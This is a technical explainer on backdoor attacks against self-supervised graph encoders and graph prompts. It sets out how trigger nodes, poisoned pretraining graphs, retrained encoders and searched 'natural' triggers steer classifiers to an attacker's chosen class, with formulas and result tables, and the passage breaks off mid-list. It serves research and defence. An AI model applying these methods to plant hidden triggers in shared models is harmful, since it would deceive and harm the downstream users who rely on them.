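# Backdoors in self-supervised graph encoders and graph prompts

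## What are graph encoders and graph prompts, and how can a backdoor get into them?

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Each node usually has a feature vector, such as a list of the words in a paper. A graph encoder is a neural network that turns a node or a whole graph into a shorter vector, called an embedding, which a classifier can use instead of the raw graph. Labels for graph data are expensive, so developers often train the encoder without any and publish it. Other people download it and add their own small classifier, often with a learned add-on called a graph prompt.

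This arrangement saves a lot of work, but the final user must rely on data and parameters that strangers supplied. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted by one of those strangers. The finished classifier works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

### How an encoder reads a graph

Graph neural networks work by message passing. At each layer, every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours, combines them with its own, and takes the result as its new vector. Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning*, give the step in essentially this form:

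$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}\};\ \theta^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of $v$'s direct neighbours, and $\theta^{(k)}$ are that layer's learned parameters.

For example, a graph might have three nodes in a line, A–B–C, with a single feature each: 6 for A and 0 for B and C. In this example, AGGREGATE is a plain average of a node's own value and its neighbours' values, without the learned weights of a real network. After one layer, A has the average of 6 and 0, which is 3, B has the average of 6, 0 and 0, which is 2, and C still has 0. After a second layer, the values are 2.5, about 1.67 and 1. C's value now reflects A's feature, which reached it through B, although A and C share no edge. An encoder with two layers therefore summarises everything within two steps of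 a node. If the task concerns whole graphs, a readout function pools the node vectors into one; an average would give about 1.72 here.

If an attacker attaches a fourth node with feature 12 to C, then after one layer C's value is the average of 0, 0 and 12, which is 4 instead of 0, even though C's own feature hasn't changed. An attacker who cannot edit a node can often still attach something to it, and message passing will carry the attachment's features into the node's embedding.

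### Pretraining without labels

Graph contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels, using a task built from the graph itself. The trainer makes two copies of the graph, called views, and alters each at random. These alterations are called augmentations. The trainer then adjusts the encoder so that each node's embeddings in the two views are similar to each other and different from those of other nodes.

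*Deep Graph Contrastive Representation Learning* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced GRACE, which *CORE* (2025) still takes as the standard example of the node-level approach. To create each view of a graph, GRACE deletes each edge with a fixed probability and sets randomly chosen feature dimensions to zero, using the same dimensions for every node in the view. Each view has its own pair of probabilities. Zhu and colleagues found that the exact values mattered little as long as the graph was not too badly damaged, for instance when both probabilities were 0.8 or below.

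The two embeddings of one node form a positive pair. Embeddings of two different nodes form a negative pair. The usual training objective, the InfoNCE loss, combines them. For node $i$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,\,v_i)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,\,v_i)/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,\,v_k)/\tau}}$$

where

- $u_i$ is the embedding of node $i$ in the first view and $v_i$ its embedding in the second;
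- $v_k$ is the embedding, in the second view, of some other node $k$, and the sum runs over all such nodes;
- $\mathrm{sim}$ is a measure of similarity, usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors;
- $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number; a small one magnifies differences in similarity.

In the three-node graph, each node has one positive partner and two negatives. If the positive similarity is 0.9, both negative similarities are 0.1, and $\tau$ is 0.5, the fraction is about 0.71 and the loss about 0.34. If the positive similarity were also 0.1, the fraction would be one third and the loss about 1.10. Training lowers the loss by pulling positive pairs together and pushing negative pairs apart. GRACE also treats nodes in the same view as negatives, passes the embeddings through a small extra network before comparing them, and averages the loss over all nodes and both directions.

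The formula doesn't refer to classes. They are introduced only when a user supplies labelled examples, so a backdoor in an encoder has to work differently from one in an ordinary classifier.

Besides GRACE, four pretraining methods matter for the backdoor experiments. GCA, from *Graph Contrastive Learning with Adaptive Augmentation* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2020), follows GRACE but deletes unimportant edges and masks unimportant features more often than important ones. CCA-SSG, from *From Canonical Correlation Analysis to Self-supervised Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2021), uses no negative pairs. It makes the embeddings of the two views agree and penalises correlation between embedding dimensions, so that the encoder cannot satisfy the objective by giving every node the same vector. DGI, from *Deep Graph Infomax* (Veličković, Fedus and colleagues, 2018), compares node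 embeddings with a summary vector of the whole graph and trains the encoder to separate real nodes from those of a corrupted copy. GraphCL, from *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (2020), contrasts whole graphs. It makes its views by dropping nodes, adding or dropping edges, masking attributes or sampling a subgraph, with a default ratio of 0.2.

### Adapting an encoder to a task

Linear probing is the way to use a published encoder that takes the least computation. The user freezes the encoder, computes embeddings for a few labelled examples, and trains a linear classifier, called the task head, on those embeddings. Veličković and colleagues tested DGI this way. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, they had 140 labelled papers for training. Linear probing leaves all of the encoder's parameters as published, including any that serve a backdoor.

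Fine-tuning continues the training of some or all of the encoder's parameters on the user's data. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?*, list two drawbacks: the pretraining objective may be a poor match for the task, and the encoder tends to lose what it had learned before. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning can also break the link between a trigger and its effect, which is a problem for attackers. Researchers sometimes write "fine-tuning" when they mean further training of the task head alone, but "head tuning" is a better name for that because the encoder does not change.

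Prompting keeps the encoder frozen and learns a small set of vectors or nodes that adapt it to the task. The idea comes from language models, but a graph prompt consists of numbers rather than text. The user finds those numbers by gradient descent on a few labelled examples, normally while also training a task head. Methods differ mainly in where they put the prompt.

ProG, which some papers call All-in-One, inserts the prompt as extra nodes. Each prompt node has a learned vector of the same length as an ordinary node's feature vector, and edges connect it to other prompt nodes and to nodes in the input graph. If a user connected a prompt node to B in the graph A–B–C, its vector would reach B at the first layer and A and C at the second. A trigger node enters the computation in the same way.

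GraphPrompt acts later, at the readout. It multiplies each node's embedding $h_v$ element by element with a learned vector $p$ before pooling, so the graph's embedding becomes $\text{Readout}(\{p \odot h_v\})$. For instance, $p = (1, 0.1)$ leaves the first dimension of every embedding unchanged and scales the second to a tenth. The prompt can strengthen or weaken dimensions of the encoder's output, but it doesn't affect the messages passed between nodes.

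Other methods put the prompt in the node features. Lin and colleagues describe these prompts as additional features appended to the graph. In the simplest case, the user adds one learned vector to every node's features before running the encoder.

### What a backdoor does and how to measure it

An attacker can backdoor an ordinary classifier by attaching a trigger to some training examples and changing their labels to the class they want. Contrastive pretraining uses no labels, and the resulting encoder outputs vectors instead of classes. The attacker therefore chooses a target embedding, a vector or region of vectors to which the encoder should map every input that carries the trigger. When a user later trains a task head on the encoder, that region will fall inside one of the user's classes, called the target class. The head then assigns triggered inputs to that class, even though the attacker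 did not tamper with the head's training.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks*, presented what they call the first backdoor attack on graph contrastive learning. Their trigger is a single node attached to the victim. The attacker could create this node by publishing a dummy paper in a citation network or opening a new account in a social network. In their example, an encoder helps sort users of a credit network into high and low credit, and a low-credit user who attached the trigger would receive a high-credit embedding. Lyu and colleagues use a slightly larger trigger of three nodes, all connected to one another. A pattern in a node's features or text can also serve as a trigger.

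Backdoors were demonstrated in contrastively trained image encoders before graph encoders. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) credits Carlini and Terzis with the first demonstration, in which they poisoned the pretraining data. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, report that they had to poison less than 0.1% of that data. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) instead altered the parameters of an already trained image encoder and showed that classifiers built on it inherited the backdoor.

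The basic measure of such an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class. It overstates the trigger's effect by including inputs that would have landed in the target class anyway, because they belong there or because the classifier makes mistakes. The flipping rate counts only inputs that a clean classifier would have placed in another class.

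Suppose a tester attaches the trigger to 100 nodes. A clean classifier would already put 40 of them in the target class. The backdoored classifier puts 85 there, made up of those 40 and 45 of the other 60. The attack success rate is 85%, while the flipping rate is 45 out of 60, or 75%. A trigger with no effect would have an attack success rate of 40% and a flipping rate of zero.

The gap can be much wider in practice. On DBLP, another citation network, Zhang and colleagues compared their poisoning attack with a crude baseline that used a randomly chosen existing node as the trigger. With a GRACE encoder, the baseline had an attack success rate of 88.2% but a flipping rate of 0%, meaning it moved no nodes into the target class. The full attack had an attack success rate of 95.3% and a flipping rate of 73.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the baseline's high score to the clean classifier's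 own errors. A high attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the flipping rate or excludes inputs that the clean classifier already gets wrong.

The third measure, the accuracy drop, indicates how well the backdoor is hidden. It is the clean model's accuracy on clean inputs minus the backdoored model's. If the clean model scores 82% and the backdoored model 80%, the drop is two percentage points, which a user without a clean model for comparison would hardly notice. The drop can also be negative, if the backdoored model does better on clean inputs.

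### Where the attacker can get in

A user may download pretraining data, an encoder, or a prompt from a stranger. The table shows what the main studies assume about an attacker in each case. The encoder has two rows because the assumptions differ between an attacker who tampers with someone else's encoder and one who trains the encoder himself.

| What the stranger publishes | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must have or know | What the attacker cannot reach |
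|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data (Zhang and colleagues) | Trigger nodes added to part of the graph, by default at 10% of the target class's nodes | A clean copy of the data, and which nodes belong to the target class | The pretraining method, its settings and all later stages |
| Encoder, altered after pretraining (Zhang and colleagues) | The encoder's parameters | A clean encoder, some unlabelled nodes and a few nodes of the target class | The original pretraining data and the user's training of the task head |
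| Encoder, pretrained by the attacker (Lyu and colleagues) | The whole of pretraining, including data, architecture and method | Nothing about the user's data, task or prompting method | The user's labelled data and prompt training |
| Prompt, with a task head (Lin and colleagues) | The prompt, the task head and a generator of triggers | The frozen encoder, the user's task and dataset, and the prompting method | The encoder's parameters and pretraining data |

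The attacker who supplies a prompt needs to know the most about the user's task, but would already know what it is, since a prompt is made for one task. An attacker who supplies an encoder may not know who will use it, and an attack that depends on a particular target class fails if no user has that class. Lyu and colleagues designed their attack for this situation.

The studies disagree about whom to distrust. Lin and colleagues argue that encoders usually come from trustworthy organisations that would notice tampering, so an attacker is more likely to use the prompt. They add that a user can read a text prompt but would struggle to interpret a graph prompt, which is a learned vector. Lyu and colleagues instead assume that the encoder's supplier is the attacker. Both positions are judgements about who might be dishonest, and a user who gets the encoder and prompt from different sources has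 reason to consider both possibilities.

The entry points also differ in how much of the poisoned data others can see. Anyone who downloads a poisoned graph can inspect the added nodes, so the attacker has to use them sparingly. An attacker who supplies a prompt never releases the poisoned graph used to train it, so Lin and colleagues set no limit on the number of poisoned nodes.

However the backdoor gets in, the attacker must still attach the trigger to an input once the classifier is in use. This is easy in a network that anyone can join, but much harder in one that a company compiles from its own records. An attacker who can attach triggers may not need to plant a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also consider an attacker who searches an unmodified encoder for a trigger that already works, and a checksum on the downloaded file does not protect against that.

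## How can an encoder be backdoored when the training data has no labels?

Changing the labels of poisoned examples works on an ordinary classifier because the examples come from other classes, so the trigger is the best clue to their new label. Contrastive pretraining has no labels to change, so the attacker has to associate the trigger with a class in some other way.

Clean-label attacks on supervised classifiers work under a similar restriction. They leave the labels unchanged and insert triggers only into examples that already belong to the target class. These attacks tend to be weaker than those that change labels. In *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the many genuine patterns in target-class graphs, which overshadow the trigger during training. Saha and colleagues tried a similar attack on contrastively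 trained image encoders in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues note that it worked far less well there than in supervised training.

GCBA (Zhang et al., 2023) includes three attacks that work around the lack of labels. In the poisoning attack, the attacker adds trigger nodes to the pretraining graph. In the crafting attack, the attacker retrains a finished encoder. In the natural backdoor attack, the attacker leaves the encoder unchanged and searches for a trigger that already works on it. In all three, the trigger is a single added node, joined by an edge to the victim, the node the attacker wants the classifier to get wrong.

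### Poisoning the pretraining graph

The poisoning attacker wants the finished encoder $f'$ to satisfy

$$f'(v \oplus v_\delta) \approx f'(v_{y_t})$$

where $v$ is any node, $v_\delta$ is a trigger node with feature vector $\delta$, the symbol $\oplus$ means that an edge joins the two, and $v_{y_t}$ is an ordinary node of the target class $y_t$.

The attacker attaches the trigger node to some nodes that already belong to the target class, then publishes the graph. This resembles the clean-label attack that did poorly on images. In a graph, however, the trigger is connected by an edge, and contrastive methods delete edges at random when they create their two views. Sometimes the trigger's edge survives in only one view. The loss then pulls together the embeddings of the same target-class node with and without the trigger, which is what the attacker wants.

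The attacker doesn't need to poison many nodes. The default is 10% of the target class, which would be about 39 papers in Cora if its seven classes were equal in size. Zhang and colleagues also tried shares from 1% to 15% and found little difference in the attack's success.

The choice of features for the trigger node matters more. The attacker doesn't know which contrastive method the trainer will use, so they train a surrogate encoder of their own and adjust the trigger's features along with it:

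$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(\mathcal{G}'_i, T_1, T_2) \quad \text{subject to } \delta \in \{0,1\}^d$$

where

- $\theta$ are the surrogate encoder's parameters;
- $n'$ is the number of nodes to poison;
- $\mathcal{G}'_i$ is the graph with the trigger attached to the $i$-th of them;
- $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the random augmentations that produce the two views;
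- $d$ is the number of features per node.

This loss does not include the target class, which enters the attack only through the attacker's choice of which nodes to poison. The trainer will later minimise the same kind of loss, so the attacker is searching for trigger features that an encoder will readily learn in ordinary contrastive training. After the search, the attacker discards the surrogate encoder and publishes the graph with the finished trigger nodes in it.

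### Choosing features that can only be 0 or 1

In a citation network such as Cora, each feature records whether a paper contains a particular word, so it must be 0 or 1. This makes it hard to search for a trigger with gradient descent, which works by making many small changes that binary features don't allow. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because Cora has 1,433 features and therefore $2^{1433}$ possible triggers.

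Zhang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice with a probability. They start from the features $\delta_0$ of a randomly chosen existing node and write the trigger as

$$\delta = \delta_0 + (1 - 2\delta_0) \odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element and $p$ contains one number per feature. If an entry of $p$ is 0, the feature stays as it was. If the entry is 1, the feature flips, because $1 - 2\delta_0$ is $+1$ where the base feature is 0 and $-1$ where it is 1.

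They then let $p$ take any value between 0 and 1 by setting

$$p = \sigma(\beta\phi)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\phi$ is a vector of real numbers that gradient descent can adjust. The number $\beta$ controls how steep the sigmoid is. It starts at 1 and rises after every pass. A steep sigmoid pushes nearly every probability close to 0 or 1, so the vector ends up almost binary. Training doesn't start with a steep sigmoid because its slope is nearly zero away from the middle, which would leave gradient descent with very small gradients.

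For example, suppose a trigger has four features, the base node has $\delta_0 = (1, 0, 0, 1)$, and the search arrives at $\phi = (2, -1, 0.5, -3)$. With $\beta = 1$, the flipping probabilities are about 0.88, 0.27, 0.62 and 0.05, so it is still mostly unclear which features should flip. With $\beta = 10$, they are about 1.00, 0.00, 0.99 and 0.00, so the first and third features flip and the trigger becomes $(0, 0, 1, 1)$.

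Finally, the attacker keeps only the $K$ largest probabilities and sets the others to zero. If $K$ were 1 in this example, only the first feature would flip. The attack budget, $K/d$, was 0.3 for poisoning, 0.15 for the natural backdoor and 0.01 for crafting. On Cora, these budgets allow about 430, 215 and 14 flipped words.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a single added node is hard for users to spot. This is plausible for the crafting trigger, which differs from a real paper by at most 14 words, but less so for the poisoning trigger. Feature vectors in citation networks are mostly zeros, so most of 430 flips would have to turn zeros into ones. The resulting paper could contain hundreds more vocabulary words than the original, which someone who counted words would notice.

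### Retraining a finished encoder

A crafting attacker downloads a clean encoder $f$, retrains it into a backdoored copy $f'$, and distributes the copy. Zhang and colleagues assume this attacker has two sets of nodes. The crafting set $V_c$ contains unlabelled nodes (216 for Cora and 125 for BlogCatalog). The target set $\tilde{V}_{y_t}$ contains several nodes the attacker knows belong to the target class. For a citation network, the attacker could collect some papers at random and pick out a few on a topic such as computer security. Neither set overlaps with the original encoder's training data.

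The retraining combines two losses. The backdoor loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bkd}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v_c \in V_c,\ \tilde{v} \in \tilde{V}_{y_t}}\big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(v_c \oplus v_\delta),\ f'(\tilde{v})\big)\big]$$

It falls as nodes carrying the trigger become more similar to target-class nodes. The clean loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clr}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v \in V_c \cup \tilde{V}_{y_t}}\big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(v),\ f(v)\big)\big]$$

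The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clr}}$ falls as the new encoder's embeddings of ordinary nodes become more similar to the old encoder's. The attacker minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bkd}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{clr}}$ over both the encoder's parameters and the trigger's features, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to clean behaviour.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Before retraining, the two encoders are identical, so the clean loss is −1. If triggered nodes have an average similarity of 0.2 to target-class nodes, the backdoor loss is −0.2 and the total is −1.2, compared with a lowest possible total of −2.

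Without the clean loss, the encoder could reach the backdoor loss's minimum of −1 by giving every node the same vector. Every node, triggered or not, would then match the target class perfectly, and the encoder would be useless. The clean loss prevents this because the original embeddings differ from one another.

This is the approach that BadEncoder took with images. The few target-class nodes do the job that changed labels do in a supervised attack.

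### Searching an encoder that nobody has altered

A supplier can publish a checksum, a short code computed from a file, so that users can confirm that nobody has changed the encoder since its release. This would expose a crafted encoder. The natural backdoor attack gets past the check by leaving the file alone. The attacker keeps the clean encoder $f$ fixed and searches only for the trigger:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{bkd}}$$

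with $f$ in place of $f'$. There is no clean loss, since ordinary nodes get exactly the embeddings they always did. The attacker needs the same two sets of nodes as in the crafting attack, and a copy of the encoder through which to compute gradients. The search ran for 1,000 passes, compared with 600 for the other two attacks.

### How well the attacks worked

Zhang and colleagues tested all three attacks on three citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and DBLP) and two social networks whose nodes are users (BlogCatalog and Flickr). They pretrained encoders with GRACE, GCA and CCA-SSG, trained a classifier on the embeddings, and attached the trigger to one victim at a time.

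The table gives their results with GRACE. Each cell contains the attack success rate (%), the flipping rate (%) and the accuracy drop (percentage points), in that order.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | DBLP | BlogCatalog | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 96.2 / 95.9 / 0.2 | 94.6 / 94.3 / 0.2 | 95.3 / 73.3 / 0.0 | 100 / 100 / −0.8 | 97.4 / 97.1 / 0.6 |
| Crafting | 96.3 / 95.8 / 8.8 | 97.3 / 97.2 / 5.5 | 100 / 100 / −3.1 | 86.5 / 83.3 / 0.5 | 100 / 100 / 1.6 |
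| Natural backdoor | 98.5 / 98.3 / none | 97.2 / 97.1 / none | 98.6 / 92.3 / none | 86.5 / 82.6 / none | 100 / 100 / none |

On Cora, poisoning and crafting succeeded about equally often, but crafting lowered clean accuracy by 8.8 points and poisoning by only 0.2. The clean GRACE encoder scored about 82% on Cora, so the crafted one would score about 73%. Cora is a standard benchmark, and a user who knew the usual score would see that something was wrong. Crafting lowered accuracy slightly more with GCA (9.3 points) and CCA-SSG (9.8 points).

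Most of this drop seems to come from retraining the encoder rather than from the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues crafted an encoder around a randomly chosen existing node, without optimising its features, the drop on Cora was 10.3 points. The drop shrank when they used a smaller crafting set, which alters the encoder less, and when they allowed the trigger more flipped features. The encoder can presumably distinguish a conspicuous trigger from ordinary nodes more easily, so learning the trigger disturbs those nodes less.

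The gap between the two DBLP poisoning rates implies that a clean classifier would already have placed about 82% of the victims in the target class, so the flipping rate depends only on the other 18%. With CCA-SSG, a success rate of 98.8% and a flipping rate of 80.0% imply that a clean classifier would have placed only about 6% of victims outside the target class. On Cora that share was about 93%, so its results are much better evidence that the trigger works.

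The pretraining method also affected the success rate. Poisoning succeeded every time with GCA on Cora, CiteSeer and DBLP, but only 73.3% of the time with CCA-SSG on Cora. Allowing the attacker to flip any or all of the trigger's features raised this rate to 97.7%. The natural backdoor did worst on BlogCatalog with GCA, with a success rate of 64.5% and a flipping rate of 57.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their optimised triggers with two simpler ones: an existing node picked at random, and a node with randomly chosen features flipped. In the poisoning attack on Cora with GRACE, the existing node had a flipping rate of only 18.2%, while the node with flipped features reached 89.5%, close to the optimised trigger's 95.9%. An attacker on Cora could therefore skip most of the work described above and flip features at random. Optimisation made a larger difference on other datasets, raising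 the flipping rate from 44.8% to 100% on BlogCatalog and from 5.3% to 84.0% on Flickr with CCA-SSG.

The crafting attack depended much less on the trigger. Even when the trigger was an ordinary existing node, the flipping rate on Cora was 77.7%, because an attacker who controls the encoder's parameters can train the encoder to respond to almost anything.

Zhang and colleagues compared GCBA's natural backdoor with LGCB, an earlier attack on supervised graph networks. LGCB needs a classifier trained on labels, so they grouped the nodes into clusters and used the clusters as classes. On CiteSeer with GRACE, the adapted LGCB succeeded 17.4% of the time and GCBA 97.2%. On DBLP, LGCB did slightly better, at 100% against 98.6%. Some of GCBA's advantage on CiteSeer may come from better information rather than a better search, because its attacker has real nodes from the target class, while LGCB's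 clusters may not match the real classes.

### When the trainer uses a different method

A poisoning attacker has to build the trigger before knowing how the trainer will pretrain the encoder. To test the effect of this, Zhang and colleagues prepared each attack for one contrastive method and used it against another. Their transfer ratio is the success rate on the new method divided by the success rate on the original one, so a ratio of 1 means the attack succeeded equally often on both. They tested each attack in 30 cases, using five datasets, three original methods and two alternatives for each method.

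Most cases had a ratio above 0.8, including 23 of the 30 for crafting. The natural backdoor transferred worst overall, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the close fit between its trigger and one particular encoder. In the poisoning and crafting attacks, by contrast, the new encoder has had some exposure to the trigger.

Their detailed results for Cora show a different order. Ratios ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 for poisoning and from 0.94 to 1.00 for the natural backdoor, but only from 0.80 to 0.92 for crafting. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the crafting trigger is paired with its own backdoored encoder and has a much smaller budget than the others. The small budget seems a likely reason, since 14 flipped words leave less room for error than 215. Poor transfer would hurt a crafting attacker least, because this attacker already has the encoder and can fit the trigger to it.

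The transfer ratio overstates some of these results because it uses the attack success rate instead of the flipping rate. On DBLP with GRACE, the random existing node that flipped nothing still had a success rate of 88.2%, which is 0.93 of the full attack's 95.3%. A trigger that had lost all its effect could therefore pass the 0.8 threshold, so the DBLP cases are weak evidence about whether poisoning transfers. The Cora ratios are largely unaffected.

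Zhang and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Their other encoders were graph convolutional networks (GCNs), in which the graph's structure fixes those weights. With GRACE on Cora, poisoning succeeded 89.2% of the time on the GAT, crafting 100% and the natural backdoor 99.8%, so the attacks evidently don't depend on one architecture. However, three of the nine rows in the GAT results (poisoning with GCA, and the natural backdoor with GCA and with CCA-SSG) are identical to the GCN rows in every digit. Two different architectures are very unlikely to produce the same 15 numbers in the poisoning row by chance. The most likely explanation is a copying error, which leaves six usable rows.

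### Victims with many neighbours

A victim with many neighbours should be harder to attack, since the trigger is only one of the nodes whose features reach it. With plain averaging, a trigger supplies one sixth of the victim's new value if the victim has four other neighbours, but only one forty-second, or about 2%, if it has 40.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect with the natural backdoor on BlogCatalog. At the default budget of 0.15, the trigger worked on all 12 victims with fewer than 40 neighbours and on 130 of the 143 with 40 or more. When they cut the budget to 0.04, it worked on 6 of the 10 victims with 30 to 39 neighbours (60%) and on 81 of the 143 with 40 or more (57%). They concluded that the gap is not obvious.

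The experiment could hardly have revealed an effect of neighbour count, because all the victims were well connected. None had fewer than 20 neighbours, and only 12 of the 155 had fewer than 40. Results across datasets are also inconclusive. BlogCatalog has about 66 edges per node and Cora about four, and the natural backdoor was weaker on BlogCatalog. But Flickr has about 63 edges per node, and the natural backdoor succeeded there at least 99% of the time with all three pretraining methods. Flickr nodes also have more features, so the same budget lets the attacker flip more of them, which may offset the effect of having many neighbours.

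### Is a natural backdoor really a backdoor?

The natural backdoor resembles a universal adversarial attack. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. The attacker usually tailors the alteration to one input, but sometimes the same alteration works on many inputs, and researchers call it universal. A trigger node that sends almost any Cora paper to the target class, even with a clean encoder, is a universal alteration in this sense.

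It can be called a backdoor because it behaves like one. One fixed trigger works on many victims and moves them to a class the attacker chose, and the model behaves normally without the trigger. From the outside, a user could not tell it apart from a planted backdoor. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a backdoor logic "naturally existing" in the clean encoder.

*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* makes a similar distinction, in which an attack that cannot steer inputs to a chosen class "degenerates" from a backdoor attack into an adversarial one. The paper's attack, GFM-BA, leaves the encoder's parameters unchanged and relies on what the paper describes as a latent backdoor already inside the encoder. Yet the paper's threat model has the attacker inject a backdoor during pretraining and release a compromised encoder. If the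 parameters do not change, the attacker injects nothing and needs only a copy of the encoder and some suitable graphs.

Control over the outcome is a poor criterion, though, because ordinary adversarial examples can also aim at a chosen class. Whether anyone planted the behaviour is a more useful criterion because it determines what a defender can do. A user can replace a crafted encoder with the original file, and a trainer can remove poisoned nodes and retrain. Neither step helps against a natural backdoor, because the original encoder is itself vulnerable. On Cora, even an encoder pretrained by a different method responded to nearly the same extent. By this criterion, a natural backdoor is a universal adversarial example in the form of a node, and the most promising remedies are to make encoders less sensitive to unusual neighbours or to screen the inputs.

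Evidence suggests that the planted attacks work mainly by changing the encoder, not just by exploiting weaknesses that clean encoders already have. The evidence for poisoning is good. When Zhang and colleagues pretrained an encoder on a graph without trigger nodes, the flipping rate was 0%, so the effect came from the poisoned data. For crafting, the best evidence is the trigger made from an ordinary existing node. Nobody had searched for features that would fool the encoder, so the trigger's flipping rate of 77.7% on Cora must come largely from the retraining.

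### GRBA and its successors

*Backdoor attacks on unsupervised graph representation learning* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presented another attack on pretraining data, called GRBA. Like the GCBA poisoning attacker, the GRBA attacker inserts triggers into a small part of an unlabelled graph, and can alter both node features and edges. GRBA is a first-order method, meaning that it uses gradients to choose the changes. It works directly on the encoder's representations and, according to Feng and colleagues, requires no prior knowledge of the downstream task.

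*GDetox* (Sui, Zhang and colleagues) describes GRBA's triggers as adaptive, which means the attacker adds different features or connections to different nodes. The attacker can therefore suit the trigger to each victim's surroundings, and a defender has no single repeated pattern to look for. However, the attacker must be able to produce a new trigger for each victim once the classifier is in use, whereas a GCBA attacker can make one node and attach it to every victim.

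Feng and colleagues tested GRBA on node classification, graph classification and node clustering, which sorts nodes into groups without labels. They report that it was effective and evasive for both nodes and whole graphs. GCBA's experiments covered only node classification, so these results are evidence that the threat extends beyond that task. Feng and colleagues describe their work as a pioneering study of backdoors in unsupervised graph learning, although GCBA had appeared the year before.

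Their claim to need no knowledge of the task calls for some caution, because they describe the triggers as disrupting the representations and increasing the risk to downstream applications, and disruption is easier than control. An attacker can push an embedding away from where it belongs without knowing anything about classes, but needs some information about where a particular class is to make the embedding land there.

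Clean-label methods from supervised learning are another source of attacks. They leave labels unchanged, so an attacker can use them on unlabelled data with little modification. Sui and colleagues adapted several to test a defence. Researchers have been developing stronger clean-label triggers for supervised graph networks, and some of those improvements may also work on encoders.

Unlike GRBA, *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) aims for triggers that remain effective when the victim uses a different training paradigm. The paper argues that existing adaptive trigger generators are too shallow and rely too heavily on the features of individual nodes, so their triggers lack variety. Its attacker instead starts from pieces of the real graph. The attacker trains a clean two-layer GCN, samples many small subgraphs, computes their embeddings, and groups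 these into $K$ clusters. The most representative subgraph from each cluster becomes the starting point for one trigger. Since these triggers begin as ordinary parts of the graph, they should look less odd than a node with hundreds of flipped words, at least before further optimisation. However, the GCN learns from labels, so the attacker needs a labelled training graph.

GFM-BA, also from 2025, combines adaptive triggers with an unmodified encoder. A small neural network takes the victim's features and a chosen target embedding, and produces the features of a three-node trigger. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* trains this generator with two losses. One pulls the victim's embedding toward the target, much like GCBA's backdoor loss. The other pushes the trigger's features to resemble the victim's, so that the added nodes don't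 stand out among their neighbours. GCBA limits the number of flipped features but has no such term, so its triggers can stay within the limit and still look very different from the nodes they are attached to.

### What the attacker has to know about the classes

GCBA does not need labels in the training data, but the attacker still needs to know some of them. The poisoning attacker must know which nodes of the pretraining graph belong to the target class, in order to attach triggers only to those nodes. The crafting and natural backdoor attackers need several examples of the class. This information is easy to get in a citation network, where anyone can read a few abstracts and tell which papers are about security, but it may be private in a credit network.

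The user's task must also include that class. It did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, because they pretrained, attacked and tested on parts of the same graph, with the same classes. But someone who downloads an encoder pretrained on citations might use it to sort papers by country. If the trigger was aimed at security papers, the classifier would then assign papers carrying it to whichever country's papers had similar embeddings. The attacker would still cause errors, but without control over which country was predicted.

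GFM-BA's attacker knows nothing about the classes in advance. They prepare triggers for several target embeddings, spread widely over the embedding space so that they are likely to fall in different classes. Once the system is running, they attach a few triggers and observe the results. GFM-BA gives the example of someone who wants to raise a paper's ranking, publishes dummy papers that cite it, and watches a public leaderboard. This attack needs no labelled examples, but it does require visible results and several attempts. An attacker would learn much less from a bank that rejects a loan application without giving a reason. Lyu and colleagues' attack needs neither labelled examples nor trial queries, but the attacker cannot choose in advance which class the victims will end up in.

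## Do contrastive augmentations weaken a backdoor or spread it?

Random augmentations can damage a trigger along with the rest of the graph. If the trainer deletes the edge between a trigger node and its victim, the trigger cannot affect the victim's embedding in that view. But Zhang and colleagues designed GCBA's poisoning attack to exploit edge deletion when it removes the trigger from only one view.

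### Where the trigger's edge ends up

If GRACE's edge-deletion probabilities for the two views are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the deletions are independent, the trigger's edge is

- in neither view with probability $p_1 p_2$;
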